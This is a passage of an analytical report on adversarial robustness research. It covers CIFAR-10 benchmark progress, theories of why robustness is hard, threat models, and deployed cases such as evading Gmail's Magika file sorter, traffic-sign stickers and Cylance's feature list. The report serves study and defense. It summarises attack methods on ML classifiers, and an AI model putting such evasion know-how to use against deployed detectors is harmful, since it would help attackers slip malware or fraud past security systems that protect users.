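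Certified results therefore tend to use much smaller budgets. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, that budget changes each value by a third of a brightness step. Later researchers raised the share by using an image generator to remove the noise that the certification method adds before the image is classified.

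Another approach designs the network so that its output can change only slowly as the input changes. *LipShiFT* (2025) tests such networks at an L2 budget of 36/255, which is about two-thirds of a step per value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. One network classified 78.5% of clean images correctly, and 71.3% under AutoAttack. Because the second figure comes from an attack, the share of images proven robust is at most 71.3%.

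One entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, a small network from 2020, has a proof at the full budget of 8/255. Its proven robust accuracy is 32.24%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy only to 32.64%. Its clean accuracy is just 44.73%, less than half that of the ranking's leader. Newer certified networks have probably done better, but far more of the field's measured robustness is based on failed attacks than on proofs.

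### A forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest that allows a comparison with progress on other AI benchmarks. Professional forecasters predicted the best result on each of four benchmarks for every June from 2022 to 2025, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. The results for June 2022 were as follows:

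| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | somewhat above the forecast |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, budget 8/255 | 70.4% | below the forecast, probably about 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress fell short of the forecast. The 66.6% figure is inferred from RobustBench, where the best result from before July 2022 that has held up dates from March 2021. If that is right, the record did not improve in the contest's first year. It passed the forecast level of 70.4% in 2023. By the end of the contest's first year, models had already reached about the level on MATH that forecasters expected for 2025.

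A year later, Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best result on MATH had risen to 69.6%. His review covers MATH and MMLU but not robustness. RobustBench's record was 70.69% in 2023 and has been 73.71% since 2024. That would also be the result for June 2025, unless one counts the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues report for their own model.

MATH started at only 6.9%, so it had more room to improve. But the difference is also large when measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers. From 2021 to 2023, this ratio grew by a factor of about 31 on MATH and 1.2 on CIFAR-10 under attack.

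Companies also put far more computation into language models. Training a small version of the language model Llama took about 4 × 10²² operations by the method Bartoldson and colleagues use, up to 40 times as many as their record CIFAR-10 model needed. But if each tenfold increase adds about two points, 40 times the computation would add only about three, so lack of computation explains little of the difference.

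Steinhardt found it worrying that capabilities had advanced faster than expected while robustness had advanced more slowly. The contest is good evidence that general progress in AI did not automatically bring progress on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about safety as a whole, because its only safety-related benchmark measures a specific kind of attack on small images.

### Almost no progress, or steady progress?

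On CIFAR-10, the share of images that the best model gets wrong under attack fell from 56% to 26%, while its clean accuracy rose by 6.5 points. If people would score about 90% on these attacked images, the field has closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the 2017 model and human performance. It did so against an attacker with full access to the model, a demanding standard. Carlini says that the field has made "very limited progress" on a problem any five-year-old can solve, but that is too harsh a description of the CIFAR-10 results.

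Carlini's list of papers grew by more than 8,000 between late 2019 and his 2024 talk, while the record rose by about 14 points, though most of those papers were not attempts to raise it. A handful of teams produced the gains since 2020, mainly by using generated images, larger networks and more computation. Thousands of other papers had little visible effect on the record.

The improvement also looks smaller because an attacker can often try more than one image. Suppose he has five randomly chosen images and needs the model to misclassify at least one. He would succeed 98% of the time against the 2017 model and 78% of the time against the current leader, or 68% if we leave out the images that had become invalid. To keep his chance below 5%, a model would need a robust accuracy of about 99%, well above the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predict for current methods.

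## Was progress slow because the problem is hard or because the effort was badly aimed?

Years of work and thousands of papers raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%. A funder deciding whether to pay for more needs to know why this took so much effort. If the problem is intrinsically hard, doubling the budget will add a few more points at best. If researchers mostly worked on the wrong version of the problem, or tested their ideas badly, past progress is a poor guide to what better-chosen projects could achieve. More money can also fix some kinds of difficulty, such as a need for more data, but not others, such as a built-in conflict between robustness and accuracy.

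### How much data robustness can need

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied an artificial task for which they could prove how many examples a learner needs. Each of two classes has a center, a list of d numbers that are typically about 1 or −1. The second center is the first with all signs reversed. An example is the center of its class plus random noise in every number. The noise is larger than the signal, so a single number is weak evidence of the class, but all of them together identify it.

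One training example is enough to classify 99% of new examples correctly. To do as well against an attacker who may change each number by ε, a learner needs roughly

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

examples, up to a constant and a factor of log d.

The reason is again that small changes add up. If the learner uses its one training example as the weights of a linear classifier, most of each weight is noise. On unaltered inputs the noise mostly cancels, but an attacker can make it add up by shifting each number in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, centers of 1 and −1, noise with a standard deviation of 4, and ε = 0.5, a classifier learned from one example gets about 99.9% of unaltered inputs right and about 2% of attacked ones. A classifier that averages ten examples gets more than 99% right in both cases, because much of the noise in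 its weights cancels.

No algorithm can avoid the need for more data, even with unlimited computing power. A learner who has seen few examples has only a rough estimate of the class centers. If every number in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from an input, and the two classes then look identical to anyone who has seen only those examples.

However, the result depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every input value is exactly 1 or −1, and the noise flips some of them. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues built this kind of rounding into a network, it needed far fewer digits to become robust. The rounding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023)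 covers later theoretical work that also found the amount of data needed depends on how the data are distributed.

Real networks partly fit the theory. An adversarially trained network learned to classify its CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack, but it got only 47% of attacked test images right. It got about 87% of unaltered test images right, so the main failure was that its robustness didn't generalize. More data should therefore help, and it did when researchers added extra photographs.

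The gains from generated images fit this explanation less well, because generators trained on CIFAR-10 add no new observations of the ten classes. In the artificial task, data generated from the original sample could not get around the limit, because the limit holds for any algorithm. The large gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that earlier training methods had not learned all they could from the original images. Part of the difficulty was therefore poor technique, which researchers later improved.

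### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

More data would not help if robustness and accuracy required different classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task where they do. The label is 1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are mostly noise but lean slightly toward the label.

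Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. Each one alone has the right sign only 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features because together they predict the label more accurately than the single strong feature does.

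An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can make every weak feature lean 0.03 toward the wrong label, and their average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 is far too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

A classifier that uses both kinds of feature can't escape the conflict. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier must side with the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. But when an attacker reverses the weak features of a typical input, the result looks just like one of these cases. The classifier sides with the weak features again, and this time it is wrong. It can resist the attack on at most a fifth of the other 95% of inputs, which gives a robust accuracy of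 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p} \times (1 - \text{clean accuracy})$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, even with unlimited data.

Early experiments suggested the same thing. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when there were many.

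Even if real images resembled the artificial task, the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy would explain only part of the results on them. In that task, a classifier that gives up about five points of clean accuracy reaches 95% robust accuracy. A similar trade-off could explain why robust image classifiers lose several points of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but not why the best CIFAR-10 model still gets a quarter of attacked pictures wrong.

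Later work also weakened the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. Any two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one value, while attacks are usually allowed to change each value by at most 8. If every possible image in each class were known, and the classes were all this far apart, any attacked image could be labeled correctly by finding the nearest known image. The original would be at most 8 steps away, and any image from another class would be at least 46 steps away.

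No one has such a list. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every dog in the training set, so the proof shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not how to learn it. People might also sometimes disagree with that classifier, since Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images that stayed within the allowed amount of change but no longer clearly showed their original class. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to current training methods. The robust models they tested did much better on training images than on test images. When they added dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, the gap narrowed and both clean and robust accuracy improved.

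Later results support them, since clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly rose together. Robustness still comes with some loss of clean accuracy, though. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, cites a certified ImageNet defense from 2022 with a clean accuracy of 84%, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier.

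### Fragile patterns that really predict the class

The weak features in the artificial task are real evidence about the label, even though an attacker can reverse them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether photographs also contain such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and labeled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled, with pictures of dogs marked "cat" or "truck".

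A new network trained on these images alone got 63.3% right on unaltered images with correct labels, when guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the network scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the tiny alterations, which therefore contained patterns that help identify real cats, although people can't see them.

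This also explains why attacks made for one network can work on another. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabeled images, and attacks made for the original network worked more often on the designs that had learned more from those images.

The experiment does not account for every adversarial example. One critic, Nakkiran, constructed some that do not use such patterns, and another, Goh, found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label version could come from visible features. But the main result is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only accidents of training, and it makes the problem look difficult. Training only for accuracy rewards the use of fragile patterns, so developers also have to teach the model which changes people ignore. Adversarial training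 does this directly, which is consistent with its survival when most other defenses failed.

Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) points to the way networks store information. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. In synthetic tests, this overlap was enough to make networks vulnerable. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists existing explanations, including fragile patterns, near-linearity and the shape of the boundaries between classes, and investigates another. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but without an agreed cause it is hard to say what a complete solution would have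 to change.

### Attackers who ignore the rules

The argument that the effort was badly aimed starts with the threat model. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty defense papers used about the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make changes no one could notice, and found no compelling example.

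The best-known counterexample in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is the altered stop sign. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to evade traffic cameras gains little from a license plate that fools only the software, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat the reviewer too.

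An attacker may not need to alter any images, because they can submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defenses that lower accuracy on unaltered images make it easier.

They also tried less restricted attacks on the leading MNIST defense, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. An attack that changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused misclassification, typically within six tries, and required no access to the model.

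Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of the argument. He thinks the total number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and attacks limited to small changes find errors very reliably. He would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one comparison, a robust model was better only if attackers used the specified method at least 7.1% of the time. He also defends research on small changes as basic science.

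Goodfellow and colleagues intended the small-budget problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and they hoped its solution would work elsewhere. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

Robustness to one type of attack mostly does not carry over to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested adversarially trained models with 32 attacks of five types, using 100 ImageNet categories. Training against elastic distortions, which warp a picture, carried over poorly to other attacks and sometimes made models more vulnerable to them. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues added four new attacks and found that existing defenses provided little robustness to attacks not used in training.

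The same thing happens outside image recognition. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained malware detectors against either projected gradient descent or MalGuise, an attack that searches for a successful sequence of changes. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against projected gradient descent, and training against projected gradient descent did not consistently help against MalGuise. A larger training budget did not reliably help.

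Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, used a task from Tsipras and colleagues to show why resisting one attack can leave a classifier vulnerable to another. The task has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An attacker who may change a single feature by 2 can reverse the strong feature, but changing a weak one shifts the average of the weak features by only 0.0002, which is harmless. An attacker who may change every feature slightly can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. A classifier can resist either attacker by relying on the features that only the other can reverse, but Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier does better than guessing on average across the two attacks.

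They caution that such simple tasks do not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The conflict was milder on real images, where models trained against several kinds of attack usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained against each kind separately. The worst case was MNIST, where a model trained against three kinds of small change had a robust accuracy of only about 50%, partly because of gradient masking.

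These results support the complaint that robust accuracy on the usual benchmark measures something narrow. They are weaker evidence that a better target would have brought faster progress. An attacker who can rotate a picture and make small changes to it is at least as strong as one who can only make small changes, so robust accuracy against the first attacker can't be higher than against the second.

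But realistic conditions can also favor the defender. Real attackers often can't see the model, and a social media site might ban a user after his first attempt to upload a prohibited picture. Gilmer and colleagues praise a project that noticed spammers misspelling suspicious words and built a filter to withstand that trick. The filter was useful even though it could not stop every attack. Realistic problems may therefore be harder or easier than the benchmark, depending on the system.

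### Better targets or better tests?

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also think researchers wasted much of their effort, but for a different reason. They attribute the lack of progress largely to a focus on improving benchmark numbers without rigorous tests. This encouraged improvised defenses that seemed to work and gave later researchers nothing solid to build on. Their main evidence in this position paper is the history of broken defenses.

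Schwinn and colleagues want simpler problems that are easier to measure, and they count the clear goals of image classification among the strengths of the earlier work. This conflicts with the advice of Gilmer and colleagues, who want researchers to give up a convenient score and work on messier, more realistic problems. A funder can't fully follow both recommendations in the same project. A detailed threat model for one real system would be a compromise, if researchers could still test it in a standard way.

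Progress on CIFAR-10 did not clearly accelerate after AutoAttack and RobustBench arrived in 2020, as it should have if poor tests were the main obstacle. Much of the later gain came from generated images and more computation. Better tests probably saved researchers from building on worthless defenses, but the bad papers may not have slowed the good ones much, since adversarial training kept improving while other defenses failed.

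### Too little computing power, or too few people?

Adversarial training needs several times as much computation as ordinary training, so university groups might have lacked the computers to make progress. No one seems to have measured how many projects this prevented, but scaling results offer indirect evidence. Bartoldson and colleagues predict a gain of about two points for every tenfold increase in computation, so a group with a hundredth of the leader's resources would fall about four points behind. A shortage of that size can't explain most of the gap between 74% and human performance.

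It could still have contributed to the bad aim, by keeping researchers on small pictures that are cheap to experiment with.

The other possibility is that many people published in the field but too few worked on defenses that could last. Carlini wrote in 2020 that people from machine learning find it hard to adopt a security mindset, and that he would rather see small improvements done well than "clearly incorrect 'groundbreaking' results". He complained that conferences rejected good defenses with modest claims, which would have discouraged such work. A handful of teams produced most of the gains after 2020, which also fits this explanation. But the same would happen if the problem were hard, because most attempts would fail however many people tried.

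### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness needs more data | Extra data raises robust accuracy | It did, but so did images generated from the old data |
| Robustness conflicts with accuracy | Gains in robustness cost clean accuracy | Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones, but both measures improved over time |
| Models rely on fragile patterns | Training for accuracy alone leaves models vulnerable | An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets every attacked image wrong |
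| Researchers chose the wrong attacker | Robustness does not carry over to other attacks | It usually carried over poorly |
| Researchers tested defenses badly | Better tests speed up progress | No clear acceleration after 2020 |
| Universities lacked computing power | More computation brings large gains | Gains were small for each tenfold increase |
| Too few people worked on lasting defenses | More such people bring faster progress | No one has tested this |

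The problem's difficulty explains the slow rise in the benchmark score better than badly aimed effort does. After 2020, capable teams worked directly on raising the score, with a reliable test and growing amounts of computation, yet they raised the overall record by only 7.8 points. The defenses broken in 2020 were based on many different ideas, none of which had offered an easier route. Further progress is probably possible, since better training methods and more data both helped, but each additional point has become harder to gain.

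Bad aim explains better than difficulty why higher robustness scores brought so little protection against other attacks. Researchers optimized for one kind of small change to the input, and their models learned to resist mostly that kind. It is much less certain how quickly they would have progressed against realistic attackers, because far fewer of them tried.

A funder therefore has little reason to pay for another point on CIFAR-10. There is no good evidence that work on realistic attackers would succeed sooner, so the case for funding it depends on how useful success would be. If a gain against real attackers were worth ten times as much as an equal gain on the benchmark, that work would be the better investment even if it progressed a fifth as fast.

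## Did the research make deployed systems safer?

Robustness research can protect a product only if attackers use methods the research covers and the company adopts a defense. Attackers routinely evade machine learning systems, but apparently with cruder methods than researchers study. Companies seem to have adopted few of the defenses, although the research has helped some of them find and test weaknesses.

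### How attackers evade machine learning

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful AI failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

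The researchers then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that people have known for decades.

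This sample of 9,000 pages leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have confidently called it harmless. The data show that crude methods are common, but they don't rule out sophisticated ones. In slides from 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The slides also describe a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Attack papers usually measure effort in queries, but a criminal might well have preferred the faster team's approach.

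Facebook checks for spam in several layers, which mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries, and few messages reach the deep learning at the end. The results are also delayed, so spammers get little feedback about which change helped.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviewed eight well-known cases that others had described as real or practical attacks. Academics or security researchers carried out most of them. In the clearest crime, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Training the system to resist tiny changes to a picture would probably not have stopped them, because they showed it the face it was meant to accept.

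Two of the cases resemble the research. Cylance, an antivirus product, had a list of features that marked a file as harmless. Someone extracted the list from the software and added its entries to malicious files, much as Biggio and colleagues had added keywords to PDFs in 2013. In the other case, Proofpoint's spam filter left information in the emails it processed. This information was enough to train a copy of the filter, design an attack on the copy and use the attack on the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked.

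*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see these models or easily query them, and an attacker can't change one feature of network traffic without affecting others. It repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so this is not independent evidence.

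### What practitioners report

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft team's interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organizations, most in security-sensitive fields. Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning (tampering with training data) and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none made products like cars or drones. One security analyst worried about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

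*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reports that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial attacks in six years.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but their descriptions show that few of these incidents were clearly attacks on machine learning:

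| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion of a model | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other attacks not aimed at machine learning | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

One of the three evasion reports was about job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. The other two were about self-driving cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose. Another practitioner, answering a different question, described a real attack on content moderation that required only patience. Users posted test comments to learn what triggered the abuse and spam filters, then shared the results.

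The survey probably overstates how much practitioners know and worry about these attacks. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for attacking and defending models, and some people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject. Even so, half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely. Those who considered evasion irrelevant mostly said that attackers could not reach the model's inputs, the attack did not fit their product, or nobody would bother to attack.

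### Would anyone notice?

Spam that evades a filter by chance looks much the same as spam crafted using gradients. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers had no means of detecting attacks on machine learning, and companies can't report attacks they don't detect. Some of the vague answers in the 2022 survey may also refer to real attacks.

Poor detection probably isn't the whole explanation, because the analysts who examined phishing pages found old tricks that still worked. Malware authors can also run a file through a "packer", a widely available tool that disguises its contents. Raff and colleagues say this is an easier way to evade modern antivirus software than attacking its model. As long as such methods work, attackers have little reason to hire someone who can design gradient-based attacks.

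That could change as companies block the easier routes. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on the model itself to eventually become the easiest option, and they see the greatest danger for governments, banks and companies whose models many others use. These attacks may also become easier to carry out, since AI agents could break 37% of the real image defenses in a 2025 benchmark. Qi and colleagues argue that past frequency is a poor guide to security risks, because an attacker who finds a rare failure can trigger it every time. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore a good reason for most companies to fix other problems first, but weak evidence that they can ignore this one for the next ten years.

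### Traffic signs

The altered stop sign became the field's best-known example of physical danger. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide traffic signs from a model or make it detect false ones. Four tested only research models. The other two each also tested a single commercial car model.

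In a study presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang and colleagues tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. Because an outsider can't see the software in a commercial car, they chose the three attacks that had succeeded in hiding physical signs from models other than the one used to design the attack. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code. On research models, two of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals, and the third worked better.

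The researchers designed each attack against two public image-recognition models, printed it and put it on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two cars recognized stop signs and three recognized speed limits, so five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two models gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove toward the sign three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

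| Attack | Year | Reported success on unfamiliar research models | Successful combinations on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The danger was real for that car, and the researchers told the manufacturer. But the attack that had performed by far the best in the laboratory failed on every car, even though its inventors had reported using it to fool a commercial vehicle of an unnamed model.

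Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that commercial cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Because one correct detection is enough for such a car, an attack meant to hide a sign has to work continuously until the car has passed. Earlier studies usually measured the share of video frames or distances at which the attack worked. Some attacks that scored between about 50% and 90% by those measures fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues accounted for the memory, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

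The test speed also matters. Suppose a sticker hides the sign in 90% of one-second periods, and that each second is independent of the others. The researchers drove at 5 mph, the limit in the rooftop parking lot they used, and started about 50 meters from the sign. At that speed the approach takes about 22 seconds, and the chance that the sticker works throughout is

$$0.9^{22} \approx 10\%$$

At 25 mph the approach takes about 4.5 seconds, and the chance rises to about 62%. Real detections are not independent, but slow driving still gives the car more opportunities to detect the sign, so the study may understate the danger at normal speeds.

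Memory can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. The cars' recognition models probably also differed from the research models in ways that made attacks carry over poorly. Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. The pattern across all 30 combinations is better evidence.

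The same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the fake has to fool the system only once. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the commercial cars, so their low success rate does not apply to fake ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving. Its attack was not among the three in the 2025 study.

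The cars were therefore less vulnerable than the laboratory results implied, and some of their resistance came from ordinary product design. A speed limit applies once the car passes the sign, so the software has to remember the sign until then. Nothing indicates that manufacturers added this memory to stop adversarial attacks.

### Defenses in Gmail and antivirus software

The best-documented use of robustness research in a product is in Gmail. When someone sends an attachment, Gmail first checks it for signs of known malware. It then identifies the file type, partly with a neural network called Magika, and sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) describes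 an attack on this sorting step, carried out with Gmail's permission.

Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so the researchers had full access to it. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. The researchers changed 13 of those bytes without breaking the file, which made Magika misidentify 90% of files for each of seven common types. They then got a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts.

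The complete attack also required malware that popular antivirus scanners did not already recognize. The researchers had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail appears to send files with that ending straight to the right scanner. Some computers might not open a file without the ending, though Ubuntu, a version of Linux, did.

The team then looked for a defense, assuming that Gmail would keep its new model private while attackers could train their own copies:

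| Defense | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model from a different random start | 10-byte attacks worked 35% of the time instead of 90%, but much more often if the attacker trained several models |
| Read different parts of the file | Attackers who trained many models succeeded more than 90% of the time |
| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy fell from 99% to 97% with a 10-byte budget and below 90% with 15 bytes |
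| Scramble the input with a secret key | A well-resourced attacker succeeded 20% of the time with 50 bytes |

They dropped adversarial training because it reduced accuracy and because attacks that exceeded the budget used in training almost always succeeded. Gmail adopted the scrambling instead. The scrambling applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses many rounds, and adds less than a microsecond per file. More rounds would hide the patterns the model needs.

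The defense still follows the cryptographers' rule because only the key has to stay secret. Its designers tested it against an attacker who trained 512 models with other keys. It does not protect against someone who steals the model and its key, and a very large number of queries could defeat it. These results also come from the designers themselves.

Cylance is the other example. Raff and colleagues write that robust machine learning was reportedly part of its response to the attack with harmless features, and they consider it one of the few workable remedies. The company could not keep the model secret, because anyone could buy the software and study it at home. They also point to the non-negative network, a defense designed for malware detectors. In the simplest version, no feature has a negative weight, so an attacker can never lower a file's score by adding features. This guarantees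 protection against one realistic attack, no matter how much the attacker adds.

### Why companies rarely use robust models

Raff and colleagues work out when a robust model is worth its lower accuracy. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on others. The two models then cost the company the same when

$$p\,(A - z)\,c_a = (1 - p)\,z\,c_n$$

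Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. The harm from a successful attack is c_a, and the harm from an ordinary error is c_n. The left side is the benefit of resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm from the extra errors on inputs that are not attacks.

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z = pA. Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of no more than 0.95 points. On average, robust image classifiers lose 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. They also fail on many attacked images, which makes the real comparison worse for them.

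But attacks can cost much more than ordinary errors. A bank can often recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has moved the money abroad. In the same example, a robust model that loses five points would be worth using if a successful attack cost more than 5.5 times as much as an ordinary error. Robust models are therefore much better suited to a bank or a malware scanner than to a photo app.

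The computation needed for robust training is a smaller obstacle than Raff and colleagues suggest. They write that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train, but the standard seven-step method of Mądry and colleagues needs only about eight times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Larger networks and extra data add to that, and a company that retrains its model every few months has to repeat the extra computation each time.

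Mismatched threat models are harder to fix with money. Malware has no natural equivalent of an image's perturbation budget, because a file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as dangerous if it still runs. Nasr and colleagues use the number of changed bytes only as a rough measure of difficulty. Adversarial training or a proof that covers changes to ten bytes would not stop an attacker who can change hundreds.

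Researchers also tend to study a model on its own, while companies use it as one part of a larger system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues describe this as part of a wider gap between the attacks researchers study and the way companies use AI. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defenses from four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 78 considered only deep learning. Only three papers gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

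### Testing tools, catalogs and side benefits

The research has probably helped companies more through its tests than through its defenses. Siva Kumar and colleagues named three free toolkits that companies can use to attack their own models: CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Participants in DARPA's GARD program also released testing software. But only five of the 28 organizations in the Microsoft study had a working knowledge of adversarial attacks, and many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already safe from them.

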